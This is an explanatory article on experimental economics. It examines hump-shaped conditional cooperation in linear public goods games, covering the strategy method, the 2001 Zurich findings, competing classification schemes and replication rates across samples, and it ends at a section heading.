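# Hump-shaped conditional cooperation in public goods experiments and what it implies for models of reciprocal agents

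## The public goods game and how conditional cooperation is measured

Conditional cooperation is the tendency to contribute more to a common good when other people contribute more. Economists and psychologists study it mainly through public goods experiments, in which the members of a small group decide how much real money to put into a project that benefits them all. Most people in these experiments either cooperate conditionally or give nothing. A minority match the others up to about half of what they could give, and beyond that give less the more the others give, so a graph of their contributions is hump-shaped. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found this pattern in 14% of their participants. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, put its share across later samples at about 10%, and note that researchers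 have usually dismissed it as noise or grouped it with other categories. The pattern poses a problem for theories of reciprocity, and for anyone building an artificial agent that reciprocates or that predicts people who do.

### The linear game

A public good is one that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others, a problem that Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, finds in environmental protection, tax compliance, strikes and teamwork, among much else. The linear public goods game reduces it to arithmetic. In the standard version each of four people receives an endowment of 20 tokens, which are worth money at the end. Each decides, without knowing what the others choose, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared project. The experimenter adds up the contributions, multiplies the total by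 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing. Someone who contributes g tokens earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member earns from one token contributed to the project. A member who keeps a token earns 1 from it. A member who contributes it gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, but the other three members gain 0.4 each, so the group earns 1.6 in total. The game is called "linear" because the project pays the same return on every token, however much the others contribute. Under other production functions (the rules that turn contributions into the value of the good), the return varies. A group hunt, for instance, may fail completely until enough hunters join.

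People who care only about their own earnings therefore give nothing, whatever they expect the others to do. But the group earns most when everyone gives everything. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the one who kept earns 44 and the other three earn 24 each. A lone contributor of 20 tokens ends with 8, while the others get 28 each.

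Gächter's general formula shows that the same conflict arises in a group of any size if the multiplier is above 1, so that contributing helps the group, but below the number of members, so that contributing costs the giver money.

### What a contribution leaves open

People contribute more than the selfish prediction but less than the group's best outcome requires. According to Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), people who play ten rounds generally start by contributing about half of their endowment and are down to 15–25% by the tenth.

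A contribution is compatible with almost any motive. Somebody who gives 8 tokens may want the others to be better off, enjoy the act of giving, or expect the others to give about 8 and want to do their share. They may also have misunderstood the payoffs. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, list altruism, warm glow, confusion, reciprocity, matching, inequality aversion and guilt aversion as proposed explanations for the same data.

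In this game, mistakes can look like cooperation. Andreoni points out that because a selfish player's best choice is to contribute nothing, a confused one can err only by giving too much. To estimate how much giving came from confusion, Andreoni compared the ordinary game with one in which players' cash depended on how their earnings ranked within their group of five. Keeping everything was still the best choice for a selfish player, but the group could no longer gain from cooperating, since one member could rise in rank only if another fell. Contributions averaged 44% of the endowment in the ordinary game and about 13% under payment by rank. Using a third condition, in which players saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings, Andreoni attributed about half of all cooperative moves to kindness. This population average does not show which people were kind, or whether their kindness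 depended on what they expected of others.

Experimenters have asked players what they expect others to contribute, and found that those who expect high contributions tend to make them, which fits conditional cooperation. Gächter gives three reasons for caution. First, players form their beliefs during the experiment, and the experimenter does not control them. Second, players may project their own inclinations onto others, in which case their generosity causes their optimism rather than results from it. Third, a free rider who expects others to give nothing cannot be distinguished from a pessimistic conditional cooperator, because both expect zero and give zero.

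Hump-shaped contributors are even harder to identify this way. Under the tent schedule, a simplified hump, a person gives x tokens when the others average x, up to 10, and 20 minus x above that. This person gives 4 tokens both when expecting the others to average 4 and when expecting them to average 16. Only the second case would reveal the hump, and it seldom occurs because groups that start near half of the endowment and decline from there spend little time in the range where the schedule slopes down.

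### The strategy method

The strategy method avoids the problem of beliefs by taking them out of the decision. Experimenters ask people what they would do in every situation that could arise, and later make one of those answers binding, so they don't have to guess what people expected. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967 for a game about competing firms, and Fischbacher and colleagues adapted it to public goods.

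In their version each player makes two decisions. One is an ordinary contribution, which they call unconditional because the player makes it knowing nothing about the others. For the other, the player fills in a table with 21 rows, entering a contribution for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the other three members might contribute. The completed table is the player's contribution schedule.

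A random draw then picks one member of each group. That member's contribution is taken from their table, while the other three make their unconditional contributions. Fischbacher and colleagues give the example of a group whose unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. If the draw picks the fourth member, the experimenter averages the other three contributions, which gives 6, and looks up that row in the fourth member's table. The entry there is 5, so the fourth member contributes 5 tokens instead of 10. The project receives 23 tokens and pays each member 9.2. The fourth member, who kept 15, earns 24.2.

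Nobody knows whose table will count or which row will matter, so an insincere entry in any row could leave the player worse off. A rational, selfish player should enter zero in all 21 rows, whatever they believe about the others. Those beliefs do matter for the prediction that the player's unconditional contribution will be zero, because a selfish player might give something in the hope that a conditional cooperator whose table counts will contribute more in response.

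Gächter and Marino Fages describe a way to combine a person's schedule and beliefs, which are measured separately, to forecast what that person will contribute in an ordinary game. The experimenter looks up the schedule's entry for the average contribution the person expects from others. Somebody with a tent schedule who expects an average of 14 is predicted to give 6. In their own experiments, such forecasts accounted for contributions in groups of 3, 9 and 30.

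Under the original design, any one table in a group of 30 has only a 1-in-30 chance of counting, so the questions become nearly hypothetical. Gächter and Marino Fages therefore also tried a variant in which the table and the unconditional contribution were equally likely to count, and found much the same mix of types.

Researchers have tested whether people do what their tables indicate. In *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, Brandts and Charness (2011) surveyed 29 comparisons, across many kinds of games, between answers given in advance and choices made after learning what another player had done. Sixteen showed no difference, which is reassuring but not decisive. For public goods games, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, had the same people decide both ways. Those with conditionally cooperative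 tables also cooperated conditionally in direct play, and those with free-rider tables gave systematically less than everyone else.

Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, raise the theoretical concern that the strategy method and direct play are equivalent in monetary terms but may not be in terms of what people care about, because an answer for one situation can change how a person feels about another. As a hypothetical example, someone filling in 21 rows might feel that generous entries in the middle excuse stingy ones at the end. Their answers would then form a hump that might not appear in direct play.

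Even with the best procedure, a schedule shows only how a person's giving varies with the giving of others, not why. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, name reciprocity, conformity, dislike of unequal earnings, confusion, and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull one's answer towards it) as possible causes of a rising schedule.

### Four kinds of schedule

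The table gives five of the 21 rows for each of four idealized players.

| Others' average | Free rider | Unconditional cooperator | Perfect conditional cooperator | Hump-shaped contributor (tent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

On a graph of a player's contribution against the others' average contribution, the free rider's schedule is a flat line at zero and the unconditional cooperator's is a flat line at the top. The perfect conditional cooperator's schedule is the diagonal. Real conditional cooperators mostly fall somewhat below it, a tendency that researchers call self-serving bias. The hump-shaped contributor, whom Gächter calls a "triangle contributor", follows the diagonal up to a turning point, usually near half the endowment, and then contributes less as the others'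 average rises. Real hump-shaped schedules are less regular than a triangle and need not return to zero.

The perfect conditional cooperator and the hump-shaped contributor have identical schedules up to the turning point, so an experimenter who saw only groups with low or moderate contributions could not tell them apart.

Selfishness alone does not produce the hump, although a player on the falling limb does profit from the others' generosity without matching it. When the others average x, a player who gives g earns 20 + 1.2x − 0.6g, so each token withheld adds 0.6 tokens to the player's earnings at every point on the schedule. A tent player gives up 6 tokens of earnings when the others average 10 and nothing when they average 20, but someone interested only in money would have kept the 6 as well. Whatever causes the decline must therefore be absent, or weaker, on the rising limb.

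### Reciprocity in a single game and in a long relationship

Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity that look alike to an observer but have different sources. Intrinsic reciprocity is part of a person's preferences. Someone who has it will sacrifice their own gain to reward kindness or punish unkindness, even if nothing further comes of it. With instrumental reciprocity, a selfish person returns favours to keep a profitable relationship going or to build a useful reputation. Some writers call these strong and weak reciprocity, respectively.

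A game with two players and an MPCR of 0.8 shows how the instrumental kind works. Contributing one more token costs the giver 0.2, which the giver doesn't recover if the game ends there. If the pair plays again and the partner matches the giver's previous contribution, the extra token leads the partner to contribute one more in the next round. That is worth 0.8 to the giver, so contributing pays. If the partner follows the tent schedule, contributing more pays only up to 10 tokens. Beyond that, each extra token costs the giver 0.2 now and leads the partner to contribute one less in the next round.

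To exclude motives of this sort, Fischbacher and colleagues had their participants play only once and told them so. A rising schedule in a one-shot game cannot be an investment in a reputation, but it could still be a habit. Otsubo and colleagues suggest that people may carry conditional cooperation into the laboratory as a rule of thumb from everyday life, where they deal with the same partners repeatedly and the rule serves them well. This explanation does not extend easily to the hump. A hump-shaped schedule cannot sustain full cooperation between two people, so it would be a poor habit to pick up from dealing in pairs.

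Repeated games are a poor place to look for preferences. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) had pairs play a game with no fixed end, in which a player could do the other a favour by approving a proposal that gave the approver a loss and the other player a larger gain. They classified 74.2% of their 132 participants as strictly selfish and 3.7% as responding to past kindness, so most of the favours seem to have been made in the hope of a return.

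Most models of reciprocity of either kind assume that people never cooperate less when others cooperate more. *Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2006) imposes this assumption on every reciprocal player in its public goods model. Hump-shaped contributors violate the assumption by giving less when others are most generous, so a model that relies on it will predict their behavior least accurately in the most cooperative groups.

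## The 2001 Zurich experiment that found the hump

The first people reported to give less when others give most were six students at the University of Zurich. Fischbacher and colleagues found them while trying to measure how common conditional cooperation is, which earlier researchers had inferred only from patterns in ordinary contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) acknowledge in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that the economist Axel Ockenfels had independently developed a similar design in 1999, but the Zurich version became the standard.

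### The students and the control questions

The participants were 44 undergraduates in their first or second semester, from various fields other than economics. They were split across two sessions and formed 11 groups of four, and each group played the standard game once. Because nobody saw anyone else's choice before making their own, the 44 sets of answers are independent observations. The students earned an average of 27.6 Swiss francs, about $21, which the experimenters considered a relatively high stake.

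Before making any decisions, all 44 students had to answer ten control questions about the payoffs, and they all answered every question correctly. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that the students understood how the game worked and what it implied for their earnings.

The questions help in judging that conclusion. Fischbacher and Gächter later used the same method with 140 new participants and published the instructions as *Web Appendix for “Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding”*. In three of the ten questions, the other members contribute 30 tokens in total, an average of 10, and the participant works out their own earnings after contributing 0, 8 or 15. The correct answers are 32, 27.2 and 23. Anyone who gets these right has calculated that contributing more lowers their earnings when the others average 10, which is where the typical hump peaks. But no question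 varies the participant's own contribution while the others give nearly everything, so a participant could pass without working out that keeping all 20 tokens would then earn about 44.

### How the die gave every entry a price

The students first chose their unconditional contribution. A new screen then showed the table with its 21 rows, which they could fill in without a time limit. Each student had a member number from 1 to 4. Once everyone had finished, a participant picked at random at the start of the session threw a four-sided die, and in each group the table of the member with that number counted.

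Suppose a student is deciding what to enter against an average of 2. The entry will take effect if the die picks this student, a one-in-four chance, and the other three contributions average 2 after rounding. In one example from the later instructions, the others contribute 0, 2 and 4 tokens. If the student entered 1, the project receives 7 tokens and the student ends with 21.8. If the student entered 19, the project receives 25 and the student ends with 11. The 18 extra tokens reduce the student's earnings by 10.8, or 0.6 each.

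The same calculation applies to every row. Only one row can take effect, so an entry against an average of 15 doesn't change what the student earns if the others average 5. Nor can it influence the others, who make their choices without seeing the table. A student who enters more than zero therefore risks a loss with no chance of gaining from it, and the size of the entry shows how large a loss they will accept at that average.

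The probability of having to pay did differ between rows. Row 11, the first on the falling side of a tent-shaped schedule, applies only if the other three contribute at least 32 tokens in total, and row 20 only if they contribute at least 59 of their 60. The average unconditional contribution was 6.7 tokens, a third of the endowment, so three typical students would have contributed about 20 in total. Anyone who foresaw this had little money at stake in the top rows. This is a weakness of the method for studying the hump, because the entries that define it are the least likely to count. However, one would expect low stakes to bias these entries upward, since people can afford to look generous when it will probably cost them nothing, and the hump-shaped contributors entered smaller amounts in those rows.

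### The 44 schedules

The students' average schedule rose with the contributions of others, so the group as a whole cooperated conditionally. Individual schedules differed a great deal.

| Type | Students | Share | Mean unconditional contribution (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | 50% | 8.4 (6.3) |
| Free riders | 13 | 30% | 2.0 (5.3) |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 6 | 14% | 9.0 (5.9) |
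| Others | 3 | 7% | 12.7 (5.0) |

Sixteen of the conditional cooperators never lowered their contribution as the others' average rose. Four of these matched the others exactly in every row. Another five had schedules that dipped here and there but rose overall, with a rank correlation between their own and others' contributions that was significant at the 1% level. (These counts cover 21 of the 22.)

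Most conditional cooperators who did not exactly match the average contribution of others gave less than it. Only 11.9% of conditional cooperators' entries, about 55 out of 462, were above that average. Fischbacher and colleagues called this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

The free riders entered zero in all 21 rows. Of the remaining three students, one contributed a single token regardless of what the others contributed, and two had schedules with no clear pattern.

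On average, the remaining six students came close to perfect matching when the others gave 10 tokens or fewer, and steadily reduced their contributions beyond that. Individual students could turn earlier or later, or more sharply. Fischbacher and colleagues had a statistical test for conditional cooperators but none for the hump. Researchers using their scheme identify the hump by eye, as Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018) explain in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*. The test for conditional cooperation cannot detect a hump, because a perfectly symmetric one has a rank correlation of exactly zero, with the fall cancelling the rise.

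The six students with hump-shaped schedules are easy to miss in the overall average. If all six had followed the tent schedule instead of fully matching the others' average contribution, they would have lowered the average entry of the 44 students by 2.7 tokens in the row where the others contribute 20, and would not have changed it in the rows from 0 to 10.

### What the six gave without knowing

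Students made their unconditional contributions before they saw the table, so these contributions are a useful check on their answers in it. The hump-shaped contributors gave 9.0 tokens on average, slightly more than the conditional cooperators' 8.4. This difference means little because there were only six hump-shaped contributors, and its margin of error is more than five tokens in either direction. Fallucchi and colleagues pooled this experiment with five later ones, for a total of 551 participants, and found no difference between the two types. The unconditional contributions are more useful for telling hump-shaped contributors from free riders, because a free rider who had just filled in the table carelessly would not contribute about 9 tokens without knowing what others would do.

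The free riders' own average of 2.0 is a little odd, given that they entered zero everywhere in the table. They may have hoped to get a larger contribution from a conditional cooperator whose table counted, but they would lose money against someone who matches one for one. Three extra tokens cost the giver a net 1.8 and raise the average by one, so the matcher adds one token, which returns 0.4 to the giver. Giving more could pay only against a schedule much steeper than matching. Against a hump-shaped contributor past the turning point, it would lead to a smaller contribution.

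The spread among the six students' contributions also shows that the tent schedule is a simplification. Their contributions had a mean of 9.0 tokens and a standard deviation of 5.9. Six contributions between 0 and 10 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 3.3, so at least one student must have contributed more than 10 tokens, the most a tent player gives in any row. Either that student's schedule peaked higher than the tent, or the student gave more when the others' contributions were unknown than in any row of their own schedule.

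### The payoffs along a tent schedule

The tent schedule is still the simplest way to see how a hump affects earnings. In the table below, the other three members all give the same amount.

| Each of the others gives | Tent player gives | Tent player earns | Each of the others earns | Everyone earns if the player matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 15 | 5 | 35 | 25 | 29 |
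| 20 | 0 | 44 | 24 | 32 |

When the others give up to 10 tokens each, everyone earns the same amount, which rises by 0.6 for each extra token per person. At 10 each, for example, the tent player keeps 10 and receives 16 from the project, for a total of 26.

Past the turning point, when the other three members each contribute one more token, the tent player earns 1.8 more tokens, of which 1.2 come from their contributions and 0.6 from contributing one token less. The other three each earn 0.2 tokens less. If they raise their contributions from 10 to 20 tokens, they each end with 24 tokens instead of 26. They would each have ended with 32 if the fourth member had kept matching them.

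A contributed token costs the giver 0.6 and brings each of the others 0.4 at every level, so the incentives don't change at 10 tokens. A player who valued the others' earnings at a constant rate would have no reason to stop there.

The total cost of matching does grow, from 6 tokens when the others average 10 to 12 when they average 20, but a limit on what players will pay for fairness would not explain why their contributions fall back towards zero. A player with a limit of 6 tokens would give 10 in every remaining row. In this experiment, 10 was special only because it was half the endowment and the middle row of the table, so it is unclear whether the students had a reason to start giving less there or were just drawn to the midpoint.

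### How much weight six students can bear

Six of the 44 students, or 13.6%, were hump-shaped contributors. Because the sample is small, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from roughly 6% to 27%. The interval reflects only chance in who took part, and doesn't account for all of them being new students at one Swiss university who did not study economics. Fischbacher and Gächter's later experiment, also in Zurich, found a share of 12%.

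Some evidence suggests that the students did not fill in their schedules carelessly. In a questionnaire after the experiment, they filled in the table again with no money at stake, and the results were almost identical. Random entries would not have matched like this. However, a student who had misunderstood the game could have repeated the same mistake, and the two tables were only one session apart.

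Fischbacher and colleagues considered a rising schedule in a one-shot game an unambiguous measure of willingness to cooperate conditionally. By the same reasoning, a falling limb measures willingness to give less to people who give a lot, but it doesn't reveal the motive. One student might have felt that a group with 45 tokens in the project no longer needed their help, while another who wrote down the same numbers might have seen an opportunity to profit. To tell them apart, the experimenters would have had to change something that matters to only one of them, such as the value of further contributions to the group, but they ran a single version of the game.

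### What the experimenters used the data for

They wanted to explain an older puzzle, why cooperation declines when people play the game repeatedly, and offered what they called a "new, tentative" interpretation. Some people contribute nothing whatever others do, and most conditional cooperators contribute a little less than the others do. If these schedules stay fixed as people gain experience, contributions will on average fall from round to round, at a speed that depends on who is in the group. Free riding would then become widespread even though half of the participants were conditional cooperators.

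Fischbacher and colleagues did not use the hump in this argument. They described the six students in two sentences of their results and did not mention them in the discussion or in the abstract of the working-paper version. This was reasonable for their purpose, because in a group whose contributions are already below 10 and falling, a hump-shaped contributor behaves much like a conditional cooperator. But they left the pattern unexplained, and so did Gächter, who six years later called the triangle contributor a "somewhat peculiar" type and did not discuss it further. In 2026 Otsubo and colleagues wrote that the rationale for the strategy had "never been systematically examined".

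## How often the hump recurs and how it is classified

Most later experiments that used the Zurich method have also found hump-shaped contributors, usually as a small minority. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, quote the resulting shares as 61% conditional cooperators, 19% free riders, 10% hump-shaped contributors and 4% unconditional cooperators, who gave the same positive amount in every row. The remaining 6% fitted no type. Hump-shaped contributors were therefore more than twice as common as unconditional cooperators, even though the latter included anyone who always gave a single token.

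The 10% figure depends on where researchers draw the line between a hump and an irregular rising schedule. Few participants fill in the table in a perfectly regular pattern. In the six experiments that Fallucchi and colleagues re-analysed, 381 of the 551 participants had a schedule that nobody else shared. Thöni and Volk noticed that the replications did not always use the same criteria, and wrote new ones to settle the ambiguous cases.

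### Searching for a rise and a fall

Fischbacher and colleagues identified conditional cooperators with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's entries rise throughout the table and −1 if they fall throughout. They had no such test for the hump and judged it by eye. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (Schäffer, Král and Kun, 2025) explains that Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia made the definition more precise in 2012 by requiring a significantly positive rank correlation on the rising part of the schedule and a significantly negative one on the falling part.

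To apply these two tests, a researcher has to know where the rise ends. Rivera-Hechem, Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues (2020), in *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a*, solved this for 188 Chilean students by trying every possible split:

1. They first set aside as free riders all students who never entered more than 4 of their 20 tokens.
2. They split each remaining table after row 2, and calculated one rank correlation for rows 0 to 2 and another for rows 3 to 20.
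3. They moved the split down one row at a time and recalculated both correlations, until only rows 18 to 20 were left in the second part.
4. If at least one split produced a change from a positive to a negative correlation at the 1% significance level, they classified the schedule as hump-shaped.
5. They tested only the remaining schedules for a positive correlation over the whole table, and classified those that passed as conditional cooperators.

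Thöni and Volk use the Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the entries as well as their order, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of a significance test. As Allen and colleagues describe the rules, a person is classified as a conditional cooperator if the correlation over the whole table is at least 0.5, or if the entries never fall and end higher than they began. A person is classified as hump-shaped if the correlation is at least 0.5 up to some turning point and −0.5 or lower from there on, or if the entries never fall before the turning point, never rise after it, and peak above both ends.

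Some schedules fit the definitions of both conditional cooperation and hump-shaped cooperation. For these, Thöni and Volk compare the person's last entry, which is for when the others give everything, with the person's average entry. They classify the person as a conditional cooperator if the last entry is higher, and as hump-shaped otherwise.

A person's classification can depend on the order of the steps. For example, someone might match the others up to 15 tokens and then give one token less in each further row, ending at 10. The Chilean search would classify this person as hump-shaped because the entries show a clean rise followed by a clean fall. Under Thöni and Volk's rules, the same table also meets the definition of conditional cooperation, with an overall correlation of 0.89. The person counts as a conditional cooperator because the last entry, 10, is above the average entry of 8.6.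 The original rank test would also classify the person as a conditional cooperator.

A person who matches the others up to 10 and then stays at 10 is a conditional cooperator under all of these rules, because their contribution never falls as the others give more.

### Sorting by distance instead of shape

Fallucchi and colleagues doubted that researchers should decide in advance which shapes to look for, so they used hierarchical clustering, which builds groups from the data. They measured the distance between two schedules by adding up the differences, in tokens, across all 21 rows. The method repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the squared differences within groups, and the researcher decides how many groups to keep.

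The final classification has five groups. The largest, with 39% of the participants, was strong conditional cooperators, who match the others' contributions roughly one for one. Another 26% were "own-maximisers", who give nothing or very little, and 19% were weak conditional cooperators, who give about half as much as the others. About 5% gave nearly everything whatever the others did. The remaining 12% were a mixture.

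None of the five groups was hump-shaped. Of the 39 people the older rules had classified as hump-shaped, 18 were placed among the own-maximisers, 13 among the weak conditional cooperators, 6 among the strong ones and 2 in the mixed group. Fallucchi and colleagues also found that 25 of the 39 were closer on average to the members of some other type than to the other hump-shaped contributors.

This is good evidence that hump-shaped contributors differ a lot in how much they give. It is weaker evidence against the hump as a pattern, because the distance between two schedules depends on amounts and not on shape. Suppose one person follows the tent schedule and another makes a smaller hump, matching up to 5 tokens and then falling back to zero by row 10. The small hump totals 25 tokens and the tent 100, so the two schedules are 75 tokens apart, while the small hump is only 25 tokens from a free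 rider's row of zeros. Clustering by this distance will tend to group the small hump with the free riders, even though that person matched the others' contributions exactly in the first six rows.

In the *Online appendix for Identifying discrete behavioural types*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018) turn their clusters into approximate cut-offs for classifying a single schedule. A schedule belongs with the strong conditional cooperators if it differs from exact matching by no more than 61 tokens in total, with the own-maximisers if its entries add up to no more than 31, and with the unconditional high contributors if it is within 118 tokens of giving everything in every row. They score each remaining schedule by counting the rows in which the person gives more than the others, plus half of the rows in which the person gives the same. People who score 5 or less are weak conditional cooperators,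 and everyone else goes into the mixed group.

The tent player fails the first three tests and then scores 5.5, because 11 rows match exactly. This score puts the textbook hump in the mixed group by half a point. If the player gave one token less in any single row from 1 to 10, the score would drop to 5 and the player would be classified as a weak conditional cooperator.

The table applies the four methods to the schedules discussed so far.

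| Schedule | 2001 rules | Split search | Thöni and Volk | Distance cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Hump-shaped, by eye | Hump-shaped | Hump-shaped | Mixed group |
| Matches up to 15, then falls to 10 | Conditional cooperator | Hump-shaped | Conditional cooperator | Strong conditional cooperator |
| Matches up to 5, then falls to 0 | Hump-shaped, by eye | Hump-shaped | Hump-shaped | Own-maximiser |
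| Matches up to 10, then stays at 10 | Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Strong conditional cooperator |

Fallucchi and colleagues defend their grouping by pointing out that it predicts how much people give when they do not know the others' contributions, a measure the clustering did not use. Strong conditional cooperators gave 10.0 tokens on average, weak ones 8.2 and own-maximisers 3.2. The conditional cooperators and hump-shaped contributors identified by the older rules do not differ in this way. But this measure is a poor test of whether the hump matters, because people who expect the others to give no more than about half of their endowment should give similar amounts whether they are conditional cooperators or hump-shaped contributors.

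### What a slope conceals

Instead of sorting people into types, many researchers fit a straight line to each person's schedule and use its slope as a measure of conditional cooperation. The slope is 1 for exact matching and 0 for both the tent player and someone who always gives the same amount.

To calculate the slope of the fitted line, we multiply each row's entry by its signed distance from the middle row, 10, add up the products, and divide by 770, the sum of the squared distances. In the tent schedule, rows 6 and 14 both contain a 6. Row 6 is 4 below the middle and contributes −24, while row 14 is 4 above it and contributes +24. Every other pair of rows cancels in the same way, so the total is zero and the line is flat at the average entry, 100 divided by 21, or about 4.8 tokens.

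Someone who gives 5 tokens in every row has a flat line at 5. The slope alone can't distinguish this person from the tent player, and the heights of their lines differ by only a quarter of a token. Yet the tent player gives twice as much as this person when the others average 10, and nothing when the others give everything.

Looking for humps among the people with a slope near zero would not help either. The person who matches up to 15 and then falls to 10 has a slope of 0.66, similar to that of a slightly weak conditional cooperator. The small hump that peaks at 5 has a slope of −0.16.

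One of the largest data sets on conditional cooperation has been analysed in a way that can hide the hump. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) uses an online survey organised by the OECD, with real payments and 7,236 participants representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants each had 10 units of money and stated what they would contribute for every average contribution by others from 0 to 10. Kovacs and colleagues reduced each person's 11 answers to a slope, which they also used as a proxy for reciprocity. A tent player with a peak at 5 would have a slope of zero, the same as a free rider. This was a reasonable choice for a study of trust in which conditional cooperation was one of many explanatory variables. A reanalysis of the 11 answers could estimate how common the hump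 is in six general populations, which student samples cannot show.

Games with only two choices hide the hump for a related reason. In *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, Eichenseer and Moser (2019) had 232 American online workers fill in the usual contribution table and play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player sends or keeps money and the other then makes the same choice. Each participant stated how they would respond to each choice by the first player. Someone who sends only if the first player does counts as a conditional cooperator, and someone who always keeps the money counts as selfish.

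The first player can only cooperate fully or not at all, so the game corresponds to the top and bottom rows of the contribution table. A tent player gives nothing in either row, and so should look selfish in this game. Seven of the workers had hump-shaped tables, and five of those seven always kept, compared with about a third of the other participants. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the tent schedule.

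Other studies miss the hump because they exclude some participants. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, compared people who never give anything with people whose schedules rise. They excluded everyone else, who made up 24.5% of the participants in their first study and 16.5% in their second. Anyone with a hump-shaped schedule would have been excluded.

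### Replications with students

Burlando and Guala ran an early replication at the University of Trento, reported in *Conditional cooperation: new evidence from a public goods experiment*. They gave their 92 participants, most of them economics students, 200 tokens each instead of 20 and raised the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.5. Six participants (6%) had hump-shaped schedules, which Burlando and Guala found "rather puzzling", and 76% were conditional cooperators. Free riders made up 8%, compared with 30% in the 2001 experiment.

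In *Measuring conditional cooperation*, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of conditional cooperators in Russia as in Zurich, but a different distribution of the other types. According to the counts in Fallucchi and colleagues' appendix, only 6% of the 160 Russian participants were free riders and 6% were hump-shaped, while 35% fitted none of the 2001 types.

The table lists these results with others, including those from the online and field samples discussed below. The figures for Russia, Zurich, Britain and France come from the appendix by Fallucchi and colleagues, who applied the 2001 rules to all four.

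| Sample | Participants | Hump-shaped | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 17 replications | Over 7,000 | 10% | 61% |
| Trento | 92 | 6% | 76% |
| Russia | 160 | 6% | 53% |
| Zurich, later experiment | 140 | 12% | 51% |
| Britain | 136 | 7% | 69% |
| France | 40 | 15% | 38% |
| Chile | 188 | 12% | 49% |
| United States, online workers | 232 | 3% | 79% |
| Hungary, online survey | 265 | 0.7% | 80% |
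| Mozambique, donations | 1,248 | 11.5% | 16% |

The share of hump-shaped contributors in the laboratory samples ranges from 6% to 15%, but chance alone could produce differences of this size between populations with the same share. The 15% in France represents only six people. A chi-squared test on the four samples from the appendix and the original 44 students gives a p-value of about 0.15.

The counts are also somewhat uncertain. The appendix totals add up to 49 hump-shaped people across the six experiments, but the main paper reports 39, although both use the 2001 rules. The discrepancy may be an error or a different reading of the same graphs. Using the appendix total raises the overall share from 7% to 9%. The Chilean figure comes from the split search, which counts as humps some late-turning schedules that other researchers would call conditional cooperation. However, Rivera-Hechem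 and colleagues classify people with very low humps as free riders, which lowers the count.

In most of the student samples, the hump is rarer where conditional cooperation is more common, partly because the shares have to add up to 100%. Among people who were not conditional cooperators, the hump-shaped share is 27% in Trento, 25% in the later Zurich experiment, 24% in France, 23% in Chile and 21% in Britain. It is 26% in Thöni and Volk's pool. Russia is the exception, at 13%. The share of conditional cooperators seems to vary most between these student groups, and much of the variation in the hump follows from that.

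Conditional cooperation can differ greatly between countries. Kocher and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional cooperation on three continents*, ran the experiment with students in the United States, Austria and Japan. In their American sample, 80.6% were conditional cooperators, which Eichenseer and Moser cite as close to the 79% they found among American online workers.

### Online samples

Chance cannot easily explain the low figures from the two online samples. If 10% of people were hump-shaped contributors, Eichenseer and Moser should have found about 23 among their 232 workers, but they found 7. They used Thöni and Volk's classification rules, so a difference in rules does not explain the gap either. At the same rate, Schäffer and colleagues should have found about 26 among the 265 Hungarians they surveyed, but they found 2, both with irregular schedules.

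Unlike participants in the standard experiment, respondents to the Hungarian survey, mostly university students, only imagined having money to contribute (10,000 forints, about $28) and received no payment. The hypothetical MPCR was 0.5. Neither of the two people with hump-shaped responses was among the 138 who correctly answered both questions about how the payoffs worked.

Schäffer and colleagues see no reason to think that payment would have changed their results much, and cite several studies in which contributions were the same with and without real money. But the average contribution can stay the same while the mix of schedules behind it changes, particularly if the type being counted is rare. The unpaid second tables from the 2001 experiment are more relevant, but those students had just filled in the same table for money and may have repeated their answers.

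Payment cannot be the whole explanation, since the American workers were paid and still produced few humps. However, their full endowment was worth only about a dollar. They were also experienced participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and may have played similar games before. Nobody has yet varied payment, experience and nationality separately while counting humps, so it is unclear which of them matters.

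### Forest users and rural households

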